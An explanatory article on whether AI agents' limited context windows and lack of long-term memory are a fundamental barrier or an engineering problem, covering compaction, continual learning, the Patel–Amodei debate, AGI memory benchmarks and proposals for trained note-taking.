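# Are context limits and missing long-term memory a fundamental barrier for AI agents or an engineering problem?

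## What an AI agent can remember, and what a "fundamental" limit would mean

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by calling a language model repeatedly. Each time, the model takes in the text of everything that has happened so far and produces the next step, which may be an answer or a request to run a command, open a file or search the web. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Agents write software, debug systems and do research. But the model can take in only so much text at once, and its weights, the numbers inside it, normally don't change after release. An agent that has spent a day learning its way around a company's code therefore usually remembers very little of it the next morning.

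Some researchers think the problem requires a new way of learning, while others expect longer contexts, better notes and more training to solve it. The answer affects forecasts of AI progress because people get good at many jobs mostly by doing them. It also matters for safety because developers do much of their testing before release, and an agent that keeps learning afterwards could gain abilities that those tests did not cover.

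### Tokens, weights and the context window

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and long words split into several. Google estimates in *Understand and count tokens* that a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The ratio varies between models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words under its current method of splitting text and about 750,000 under its older one. One model can therefore read about a quarter less text than another with the same token limit.

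A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, as Sandlund notes in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Whatever a model has learned about grammar or Python is spread across its weights in a form that nobody can read like a document. The weights normally stop changing when training ends. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff on its page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the flagship model it began to release in September. Astra depends on the text it receives for anything that happened after April.

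That text is the context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the mass of text used in training. The window includes the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, every message, tool result, image and document, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it generates before it answers. Anthropic's service returns an error if the input alone is too long, and the output stops if the model reaches the limit while writing.

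Within the window, the usual type of model (a transformer) relates tokens to one another through attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones to weigh their relevance. When the model reaches a variable name on line 400 of a program, attention can link it to line 3, where the programmer defined it. In the classic design, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation attention requires.

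The model itself keeps nothing between calls. The harness, which is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies the tools, assembles the context for each call and sends all of it. Providers can store the attention results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. This saves money, but Anthropic points out that cached text still occupies the context window.

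### A coding agent's working day

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works through a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user types anything, the context already holds several hundred lines of standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The user then asks Codex to fix a TypeError (the error Python raises when a value is of the wrong type) in the file main.py.

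On the first call, the model outputs a request to print the file. The harness runs the command and appends the whole file to the context. On the second call, the model locates the fault on line 42 and outputs a patch. The harness applies the patch and appends a confirmation. On the third call, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and appends the long test log. Nothing has been removed from the context, so the fourth call would have to include the instructions, the user's question, the file, the model's remarks, the patch and the log.

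In the paper's example, the test log is enough to overfill the usable context. Filling a window of a million tokens usually takes longer. If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the harness intervenes when the window is 95% full, a threshold Tirmazi and colleagues give as typical, the agent can take about 190 steps first. It could reach that point in a morning, since a single message from the user can set off dozens of steps.

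At that point the harness replaces the long history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Codex does this by sending the entire conversation to the model with an instruction to summarise it. The agent's work in the afternoon then depends on what the summary kept. Without the details of the failing tests, the agent may leave the bug unfixed even if it still has the decision about line 42, and without that decision it may never finish applying the fix it had already chosen. The full transcript is still on the disk, but the harness no longer sends it to the model. A second compaction later in the day works on text that already contains the first summary, so it can lose more details and cannot restore those lost at noon.

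When the user closes the session in the evening, the model's weights have not changed. The repaired main.py and the transcript are saved, but the next session opens with only the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and a new message. The model no longer has the other information the agent gathered, such as which files mattered, which approaches failed, and the user's remark that nobody on the team touches a certain module. The remark will be available only if someone, or the agent itself, wrote it into a file that the harness loads or the agent later opens. The user could reload the old transcript, but it would take up space in the context window, and it was already too long the day before.

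So an agent's information can live in three places, and they differ in how it gets in and how it comes out again.

| Place | How information gets in | How the model uses it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts them, usually over very many examples | Every computation runs through them, with no search | Until the developer trains them again |
| Context | The harness adds messages, files and tool results | Attention can reach any token in the window | Until compaction or the end of the session |
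| External files | The agent, the harness or a person saves notes, code, transcripts or database entries | The harness or a tool first copies the relevant part into the context | Until someone deletes or overwrites them |

Agents usually keep persistent memory in files that carry over from one session to the next. These files can grow almost without limit, but the model can use a passage only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment and places it in the context window. A note in the window can change what the model does without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the window and needs no search, but users often cannot add to it. OpenAI, for example, lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

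### From 1,024 tokens to a million

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a context window of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of print. According to Sandlund, the limit doubled with each generation up to GPT-4 in 2023, which would put it at about 8,000, and then rose to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo that November. GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Windows of a million tokens became ordinary in 2026. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic announced that length for two of its models with no surcharge for long requests.

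By late 2026, most leading models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. OpenAI followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest top model, and for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon takes up to a million tokens of input and output combined, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Even Muse Ember, the smallest model Meta offers, has a million, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

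That is about a thousand times GPT-2's window, reached in a little over seven years. For comparison, Sandlund puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens, the US tax code at roughly 3 million and the source code of the Linux kernel at about 300 million. A current model can take in ten novels of that length at once, or a third of the tax code. A coding agent working on Linux can see about 0.3 per cent of the code at once.

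Some companies, mostly smaller ones, claim larger numbers, which need to be read with some care. The start-up Subquadratic sells a model called Savant with a window of 4 million tokens, according to Dotson (2026) in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*. It had announced 12 million in May, but Sandlund lists that figure as a research result and the model the company shipped as a 1-million-token preview. Another start-up, Magic, claimed 100 million in 2024. The largest recent figure comes from 0G Labs, whose 0GM-2.0 can draw on 120 million tokens, according to Riley (2026) in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*. The model retrieves passages from a built-in store as it works, so this figure is not the size of its window, and the design falls somewhere between a context and an external file. 0G Labs itself ran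 the tests of long memory on which the model scored well.

A window's size is also only an upper bound on what a model can use, because accuracy tends to fall as the context fills, an effect known as context rot. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Dotson that the firms his company works with typically stay between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million. He sells longer windows, so he is not a neutral source, but his account suggests that customers may use much less context than models accept.

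### Long tasks and learning across tasks

People who say that agents "lack memory" can mean two things, which have different remedies. An agent can lose track of information within a single long job, for example when a summary of its earlier work leaves out the failing tests. It can also fail to improve from one job to the next. After fixing a hundred bugs in the same code, a human programmer knows where the trouble usually lies, which tests to distrust and whom to ask. An agent that starts each job with the same weights and an empty context is not much better at fixing the hundredth bug than the first.

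Solving one of these problems need not solve the other. With perfect compaction, the agent in the example would finish every job it started but get no faster over the year. A model whose developer retrained it every night on the day's work might improve from week to week and still lose its place in the middle of a job. The ability the first agent lacks is usually called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after release, by any mechanism, without losing earlier abilities. The definition includes that last condition because a neural network that trains on new material can lose some of what it could do before (catastrophic forgetting).

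The two problems become one if the context is long enough, because an agent that could keep its whole working life in context would not need to carry anything over to the next job. If a working day fills a million-token window once, a year of 250 working days comes to 250 million tokens, which is 250 times what the leading models accept and about twice what 0G Labs claims for its store. That isn't an absurd engineering target, but reaching it would only ensure that the experience fits. Much of the dispute is about whether in-context learning can turn a year of transcripts into a year's worth of skill.

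### What "fundamental" could mean

The word "fundamental" covers at least three claims in this debate, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

In the strongest sense, a limit is fundamental if no amount of money or ingenuity could overcome it. For example, Tirmazi and colleagues prove that no summary shorter than a certain length can answer a given set of possible questions within a tolerated error rate, whatever program writes it. This proof applies only to the summary. It doesn't rule out an agent that also keeps the full transcript on disk and searches it when a question comes up.

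A weaker claim is that something is impossible at an affordable cost. For example, an agent could avoid carrying an old summary forward by writing a fresh one from the full history each time the user asks something. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 per question and take about 26 minutes, before the model began to answer. This is possible in principle, but hardly anyone would accept the expense and delay. Cost limits are real but they change, as the surcharge on long requests did for Anthropic's customers, so a claim of this sort should come with a date and a price.

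The third claim is that the goal is out of reach without a new way of learning. On this view, machines could learn on the job, perhaps cheaply, but the present methods (training before release, in-context learning, stored notes, occasional retraining) will not get them there however far developers push them. Most of the argument about continual learning is about this claim. It is also the hardest to test, because a failure of today's agents could mean either that the methods are wrong or that they are merely underdeveloped.

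An engineering problem, by contrast, is one that more compute, training and software can solve with known methods. A fair test of "known" is whether researchers have already published the method and shown it working at some scale. The store in 0GM-2.0 passes this test. According to Riley, it builds on a technique that researchers at EverMind AI published in March 2026 and had tried on models of up to 4 billion weights, and 0G Labs rebuilt it at 35 billion. If work of this kind keeps improving long-term memory, the limit is an engineering problem, even if the work takes a decade. If overcoming the limit requires a learning rule that nobody has today, it is fundamental in the third sense, even though finding that rule would remove it.

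## The case that current systems lack a necessary way of learning

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published a widely read essay called *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.) The essay argues that AI needs a new way of learning. Patel wrote it as a frustrated customer and said that he isn't an AI researcher.

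### Coaching a model and coaching an employee

Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models to produce his show, including to make automatic transcripts readable, find passages worth posting and help him write essays. Language models ought to be strongest at short tasks like these, where both the input and the output are text. He rated the results about five out of ten and still hired a person to do the transcripts.

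A new human editor might also start at five out of ten, but it bothers Patel that the model, unlike the editor, doesn't improve. His own editors noticed small things for themselves, such as what his audience responds to and what excites him, and changed how they worked. He can rewrite a model's standing instructions, but he found this produces nothing like the improvement he sees in an employee. He thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise.

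Patel uses an analogy with teaching the saxophone to explain why better instructions don't solve the problem. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, each student instead gets a single attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never practised, reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and also fails, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thinks no version of the notes will ever be good enough. Each student represents a new session with the same weights, and the notes represent the prompt.

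The comparison works because much of playing the saxophone can't be put into words, but it's less clear how much office work is like that. The students in the story are also beginners, whereas a language model starts each session already knowing a great deal about editing or Python. A closer comparison might be an experienced player reading notes on how a particular band likes to work, and those notes would probably help considerably. Patel accepts some of this, since he expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. But even there, he had often seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary made at compaction left out the reason for it.

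He also reports that models do learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first several suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model his version, its next suggestions are good. The model can evidently pick up his taste from a few examples, but it has no way to keep what it learned once the session ends. An obvious reply is to save the examples and load them next time, and the opposing case starts from replies like this.

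Further training on Patel's own material would change the weights, but he doesn't think it resembles the way his editors learned. Somebody would have to build a separate set of exercises for each part of the job. He considers whether a smarter model could invent its own exercises from his feedback, and he thinks this sounds very hard and may not generalise. (Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the difference from human learning is one of degree.)

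In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel repeats the saxophone story, now with an infinite queue of students, and still argues that agents can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can pass only text files from one session to the next.

### What the laboratories pay for

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds a second argument, based on how AI companies spend their money. A supply chain of firms builds practice environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argues that AGI isn't imminent unless models will soon learn on the job, and that if they will, there is no point in teaching them these skills beforehand, since people don't rehearse every program they might need. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares spending billions on experts' worked examples to the era of expert systems,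 when companies paid specialists to put their reasoning into code.

One objection is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of the model learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one workplace. At a dinner he attended, a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell). An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel agrees, but thinks it wouldn't be worthwhile to build one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a human assistant can learn both from a few remarks.

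Another objection is that current training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

The spending is evidence about the next year or two, but only weak evidence that present methods have a ceiling. A laboratory that expected to have a humanlike learner in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year. Patel himself expects gradual progress. He compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

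### Why imitation might not produce a learner

Patel starts from what he has seen models fail to do. There is also a more technical argument about why they would fail. Language models acquire much of their ability by imitation, which means predicting the next token in text that people wrote. People learn, and their learning leaves traces in what they write, so one might hope that a good enough imitator would pick up the ability to learn as well. The argument against that hope has four premises:

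1. Learning in the full sense changes what a system can do, as well as which facts it has to hand. A program that learns an Atari game from scratch begins with random moves and becomes an expert by adjusting its weights over a very large number of steps, and its later learning builds on its earlier learning.
2. A language model's weights stay fixed after release. Anything it learns in a session has to exist in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads the context.
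3. To imitate a learner over a long period, the model would therefore have to reproduce, inside those temporary values, everything that the learner's own changing weights would do.
4. Imitation training can only find computations that a transformer can perform with fixed weights, and a different large-scale learning algorithm running for millions of steps is not one of them.

Proponents of this view conclude that a frozen model trained to imitate people won't learn as people do, no matter how much human writing its training included or how long its context window is.

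The fourth premise would not apply to an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner's own. Real transformers cover a much narrower range of programs. According to the argument, a frozen model can still imitate a few steps of learning, or write like someone who has just spent a month on an introductory mathematics course, but it could not imitate a person through years of building a field that is absent from its training data.

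Critics mostly reject the fourth premise. Some point to a conjecture that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. If so, a model might learn a great deal from its context before reaching a limit, and the developer could then train what it learned into the weights and repeat the process. Defenders answer that Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses available to it, and that the ideas of a really new field would be far outside that set. Part of this dispute is empirical, since the argument includes no estimate of how much a frozen model can learn from a long context.

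Other critics reject the first premise. They consider an agent to be learning continually if it stores new facts in a database and looks them up when needed, and they see no good reason for a definition that excludes this. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which some critics say makes the whole account out of date. But the weights still stay fixed after release, so the second premise still holds.

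Nothing in the four premises rules out continuing to train the model's weights on an agent's experience. The agent would then learn through the training process rather than from imitation. So even if every premise is true, the argument counts against models whose weights are frozen, but leaves open whether a language model could be the base of a system that learns.

### A missing part or the wrong foundation

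People who agree that something is missing disagree about how much would have to change. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott distinguish three kinds of advance: incremental engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think continual learning is the only gap on their list that needs more than incremental engineering. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, though they call this the most uncertain of the gaps.

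Patel likewise expects the advance to come. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn office work as easily as a person does. He expects this to matter enormously, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In that interview, in November 2025, he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Someone who generalises well can learn a job from a few corrections, so poor generalisation would limit an agent even if it never forgot anything. But Sutskever also described the field as moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, which suggests that he thinks the problem can be solved,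 though not by larger training runs alone.

Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, holds a similar view. In October 2025 he told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and to ask why people don't already give that person's work to Claude or Codex. "Currently, of course they can't," he said, in a passage Simon Willison quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. One of several reasons he gave was the lack of continual learning. He put AGI about ten years off and called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. Transformer reported in January 2026 that he expected a major change in the algorithms behind language models, and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. This would take substantial research, but he isn't proposing that the field start again.

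Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), objects to the way language models learn. They learn to produce what a person would have written, and in his view this gives them no goal, so nothing that happens in the world can show whether they were right or wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, with no separate training phase, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he doesn't think language models are a good place to start. Adding better memory to a language model would not address his main objection.

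Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong base, but for a different reason. Khoja and Hiscott cite his view that AI may need more fundamental advances before it can understand how the physical world behaves. He has also listed persistent memory among the missing abilities, but it isn't his main argument.

Whichever base turns out to be right, a humanlike learner would have to do more than avoid forgetting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it was trying to solve, and learn the new material without overwriting the old. Most technical work concentrates on preventing overwriting. Patel's editors gather what they need to learn from and identify problems without being asked, but developers still mostly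 do both for models.

### A score of zero

The best-known measurement behind this view is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people. The tasks cover ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

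Of the 10 points for memory storage, 4 are for associations, 3 for the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The tester presents material, gives the model 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then asks about the material in a new session with external tools such as internet search switched off. In one test, the model reads a new 3,000-word story and must later explain its plot and the characters' motives. In another, it must recall a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a third, the user mentions a new body weight and a week later asks for a calculation that depends on it.

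The result was almost inevitable, because a model with fixed weights can't pass unless something puts the old material back into its context. The score of zero confirms that the model itself has no long-term memory. It doesn't measure how badly an agent does without that memory, because an agent would normally keep notes and search them.

Hendrycks and colleagues would not be persuaded by this, since they regard such workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. They argue that very long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention, and don't scale to jobs that build on days or weeks of experience. They also don't accept retrieving facts from a store as a substitute for a memory that takes in experience as a whole. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. The score is not evidence for their claims about how well the workarounds perform.

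*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also gives zero for every part of memory storage, but it reworks the same scores and adds no new test of memory. It averages those scores in several ways that keep strength in one ability from making up for the absence of another, so a zero counts for more. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models with fixed weights would presumably also score zero on memory storage under the same conditions.

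### What the view predicts

If current systems lack a necessary way of learning, agents with fixed weights should gain little from practice. They might improve at first, as they record the obvious facts about a workplace in their notes, and then level off while a human colleague kept getting better. Patel has said that an AI video editor would satisfy him if, after six months, it understood his channel and preferences as well as a person would. An agent that kept improving for months through its notes alone would be strong evidence against his view.

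The view also predicts that notes will preserve facts better than skill. A researcher could test this by having one agent work on a long series of related jobs and then giving its notes to a fresh copy. If the view is right, the copy will know where the files are and which tests to distrust, but it will do worse than the first agent does with its full history in context, and the gap will be wider in work that depends less on text. If better note-taking closed the gap, the problem would look like an ordinary engineering problem.

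Finally, if this case is right, people would still have to do much of the learning. Laboratories would keep paying experts to write exercises for one occupation after another, and employers would keep hiring people for jobs whose separate tasks a model can already do. This prediction is the hardest to interpret because unreliable agents would lead to much the same result. In 2025, Greenblatt thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding agents back on most useful tasks.

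None of these predictions distinguishes Patel's position from Sutton's, but developers' attempts to build continual learning on top of language models could. If a model improved steadily from week to week and chose what to learn from its own work, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's position. Patel expects this to happen eventually.

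## The case that memory is a matter of resources and engineering

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that AI needs a new way of learning before it can do most valuable work. In his replies to Patel, he argues that the gap matters less than Patel thinks, because models could transform the economy without ever learning on the job. He also argues that developers can close most of the gap with methods they already have or nearly have. Only the second claim bears on whether the limit is fundamental.

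### Amodei's replies to Patel

Amodei made both claims in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*. For the first, he imagined ten million Nobel-class biologists who couldn't absorb any new information. He said they would be limited but would still make a lot of breakthroughs. For the second, he pointed out that models already learn from what is in their context, and said that nothing in machine learning prevents a context of 100 million words, "roughly what a human hears in their lifetime". He thought this would fill many of the gaps, though not all.

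With Anthropic's current tokenizer, 100 million words is about 180 million tokens, or 180 times the context window of its best models. That word count is probably too low an estimate for a lifetime. Over 80 years, it comes to about 3,400 words a day, or less than half an hour of speech, and most people hear more than that. But an agent that has to learn a job needs only a year or two of experience.

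A week later, Amodei told John Collison, host of the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, that continual learning is already present "a little bit" and that developers will find ways to get more of it. They might train a model specifically to learn from its context, or update its weights while it works. He saw the problem as the latest of several supposed walls. Critics had said that models couldn't write coherent text, handle meaning in addition to grammar, or reason, and he thinks models can now do all three. He compared the belief in a fundamental wall to vitalism, the nineteenth-century idea that living things are made of a different kind of matter from everything else.

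This record is a good reason to distrust claims of impossibility, but it doesn't show that engineering alone overcame the earlier barriers. Models learned to reason after developers began using reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems in writing. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need a breakthrough of that size. Amodei told Kantrowitz that the problem would be solved by "scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". Some of this disagreement may be about what to call the same advance.

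Amodei gave his fullest answer in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Training before release (pretraining on text, then reinforcement learning on tasks) gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has. In-context learning does part of what on-the-job learning does for people, though Amodei called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He added that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He said training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he wasn't sure and allowed that there might be gaps.

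Patel objected that context windows had grown quickly until 2023 and then roughly stopped, and that people find that models get worse with much longer contexts. "This isn't a research problem," Amodei replied. "This is an engineering and inference problem." (Inference means running a model after training.) To serve a long context, a company has to keep the whole key-value cache in its chips' memory and move it around efficiently. Amodei said quality can drop when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. The remedy would be to train on long contexts too. Patel asked whether that would mean fewer training examples for the same computing power, but dropped the question before Amodei answered.

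Amodei's remark about engineering referred only to context length, though it sounds broader when quoted alone. He treated a single model that learns on the job as a separate goal that Anthropic was still working on and had a good chance of reaching within a year or two. He gave no measurements to support his explanation of why quality falls, and his company sells long contexts.

Amodei answered Patel's argument about laboratories' spending on practice environments by comparing reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, so the purpose of many practice tasks is to produce a model that can also handle tasks that weren't included. This is a plausible explanation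 of the spending, and it weakens Patel's evidence. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling how much more text models need than people do. He guessed that this doesn't matter, because pretraining does some of what evolution did for the human brain.

### Jobs that are already written down

Programming is the best case for this view. Amodei said that when engineers complain about Claude Code, its lack of experience at the company isn't one of their main complaints. Patel replied that programming is special because the codebase acts as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his position, since it would mean that reading the codebase can give a model the knowledge a new engineer takes six months to learn.

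I think both of them are right about the codebase, which makes the disagreement one about other jobs.

When the knowledge a job requires is already written down, reading it can replace months of experience. Otherwise, someone has to write it down first, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thinks workplaces could do this over time. Patel also distrusts engineers' reports about their own productivity, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20 per cent less done.

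In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the comparison with an employee. He likens the AI industry to aircraft builders who stopped trying to build a bird long ago and are now turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He argues that language models reason differently from people, and that systems built on them will learn continually, also in a different way. He expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Part of his evidence is that ChatGPT's memory feature had become much better for him, which is encouraging but doesn't show how far such features can go.

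In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, had already responded to the saxophone story. He points out that the next student can receive far more than a page of notes, including millions of tokens of searchable records and any tools that earlier students built. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as she likes. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The example is fanciful, but it shows that an external file can hold a working program as well as advice, so some skills that nobody could put into words can still be stored outside the weights.

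He has more ordinary remedies for Patel's other complaints. A comment in the code could explain why an optimisation is there, so that the reason survives compaction. A collection of Patel's rewritten paragraphs could give a new session examples of his style. In 2026, Mowshowitz said he would bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks if it got the attention a new editor gets over six months. It would need extensive notes and, for now, some continual human supervision. The need for supervision is a major limitation because Patel wants an editor who needs less of it as the months go by.

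### Training a model to write its own notes

Developers could also train models to keep better notes. After finishing a job, an agent would write a short list of memories, such as a company's preference for communicating in German, that the harness would load into every later session. It would also write detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which would stay on disk until the agent looked it up in a later session.

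Agents already write notes for fresh copies of themselves, but often badly. To write a useful note, a model has to separate what it learned on the current job from what any fresh copy would already know, and predict how that copy will react to the note. Some models also bring up stored notes that have nothing to do with the task. Supporters of this approach think models have not been capable enough at note-taking, and that training can fix this.

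The training would delay the reward. Instead of scoring the model as soon as it finishes a task, the developer would give its notes to fresh copies, set them further tasks and score all the runs together. One simple version of the reward is:

R = S₀ + S₁ + … + Sₙ − λ(m/C)

Here S₀ is the score on the original task, S₁ to Sₙ are the scores of the copies that received the notes, m is the length of the notes, C is the size of the context window, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. A note is worth keeping only if it raises the scores of later copies by more than the penalty for its length.

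The choice of later tasks matters as much as the formula. As a rough first guess, 89 per cent of them would be similar to the original, 10 per cent quite different and 1 per cent identical. The model learns from the different tasks to ignore notes that don't apply. Because identical tasks are rare, it usually gains more from recording general lessons about the workplace than from copying out a whole solution. A longer chain of runs would also reward the model for correcting and deleting old notes. However, the length penalty could push models towards notes so dense that people can't read them.

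This is a sketch of a training method, so it can't show how well the result would work. But the method needs no new architecture and no weight updates after release. The context window might also take a long time to fill. Suppose an agent has a million-token window, keeps half of it free for the current job, and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten jobs a day. The other half fills up in 50 days. If the agent adds only 1,000 tokens a day, it lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and condense them, whereas it would not inherit changes made to the old model's weights for one customer.

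### How many tokens are there in a year of work?

The other approach is to keep much more of the original experience in context. How long a period this could cover depends heavily on what the agent records. At 30,000 tokens a day, a context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work, which is long enough for most people to learn a job well.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets a very different result in a 2025 essay on long contexts by supposing that an agent records its computer work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each. At 500 tokens a second, a million tokens last about half an hour. Fifteen million last 8 hours and 20 minutes, or about one working day rather than two working years.

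Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens a person processes in a day, counting text alone. A person might read 30,000 tokens and think for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000, and Epoch AI rounds the total to 100,000. The table compares these figures with those for the coding agent described earlier, which filled a million-token window once a day.

| What the agent records | Tokens per working day | How long 15 million tokens last | Tokens in a year of 250 working days |
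|---|---|---|---|
| Two screenshots a second for eight hours | 14.4 million | About 1 day | 3.6 billion |
| A coding agent's full transcript | 1 million | 15 days | 250 million |
| A person's reading and thinking, as text | 100,000 | 150 days | 25 million |
| A selection of text | 30,000 | 500 days | 7.5 million |

Getting from the first row to the last means keeping one token in 480. Much of that reduction should be easy, because two pictures of a screen taken half a second apart are usually almost identical. Getting from a coding agent's transcript to the last row means keeping about one token in 33, which is harder. Test logs are repetitive, but the agent has to decide what to drop before it knows which details will matter next month. For a video editor, the useful information may be in the exact frame where a cut falls, which a text record could miss. So the optimistic figure holds only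 if people do the job mostly in text, or if the agent is already good at choosing what to keep.

Epoch AI accepts that a text summary loses some of this tacit knowledge but suggests ways around it. A model could use idle time to connect new information with what it already has. It could also store what it has learned in a trained key-value cache, which can hold more detail than a written summary. With a large enough context window, it would have to compress less.

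Hardware memory is growing quickly, but the context windows of leading models haven't kept up. The fast memory in one connected system of Nvidia chips rose from roughly 1 terabyte to 14 with the generation that arrived in 2025, and under Nvidia's plans at the time it would reach 147 terabytes in data centres by 2028. Epoch AI reported that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year, at a time when Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a million tokens. At that rate, leading models would have passed 30 million tokens by late 2026, but most still accept about a million. Cost may be the reason, since Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens but held it back because it was too expensive.

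More chips also would not remove the wait for results. If an agent has to work for weeks before anyone can tell whether a new training method helped, each experiment will take weeks. Researchers can run experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before they can choose the next experiment.

### People also rely on notes

Defenders of the engineering view point out that people forget almost everything too. Someone who read a textbook a year ago can't recite it, and an office would soon stop working without its files. People can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, while a model can hold several novels in its context and read a document about as quickly as a person recalls a fact. Defenders argue that if people can do their jobs with such a small working memory, a model with a huge one and good files should be able to do them too, without changing its weights.

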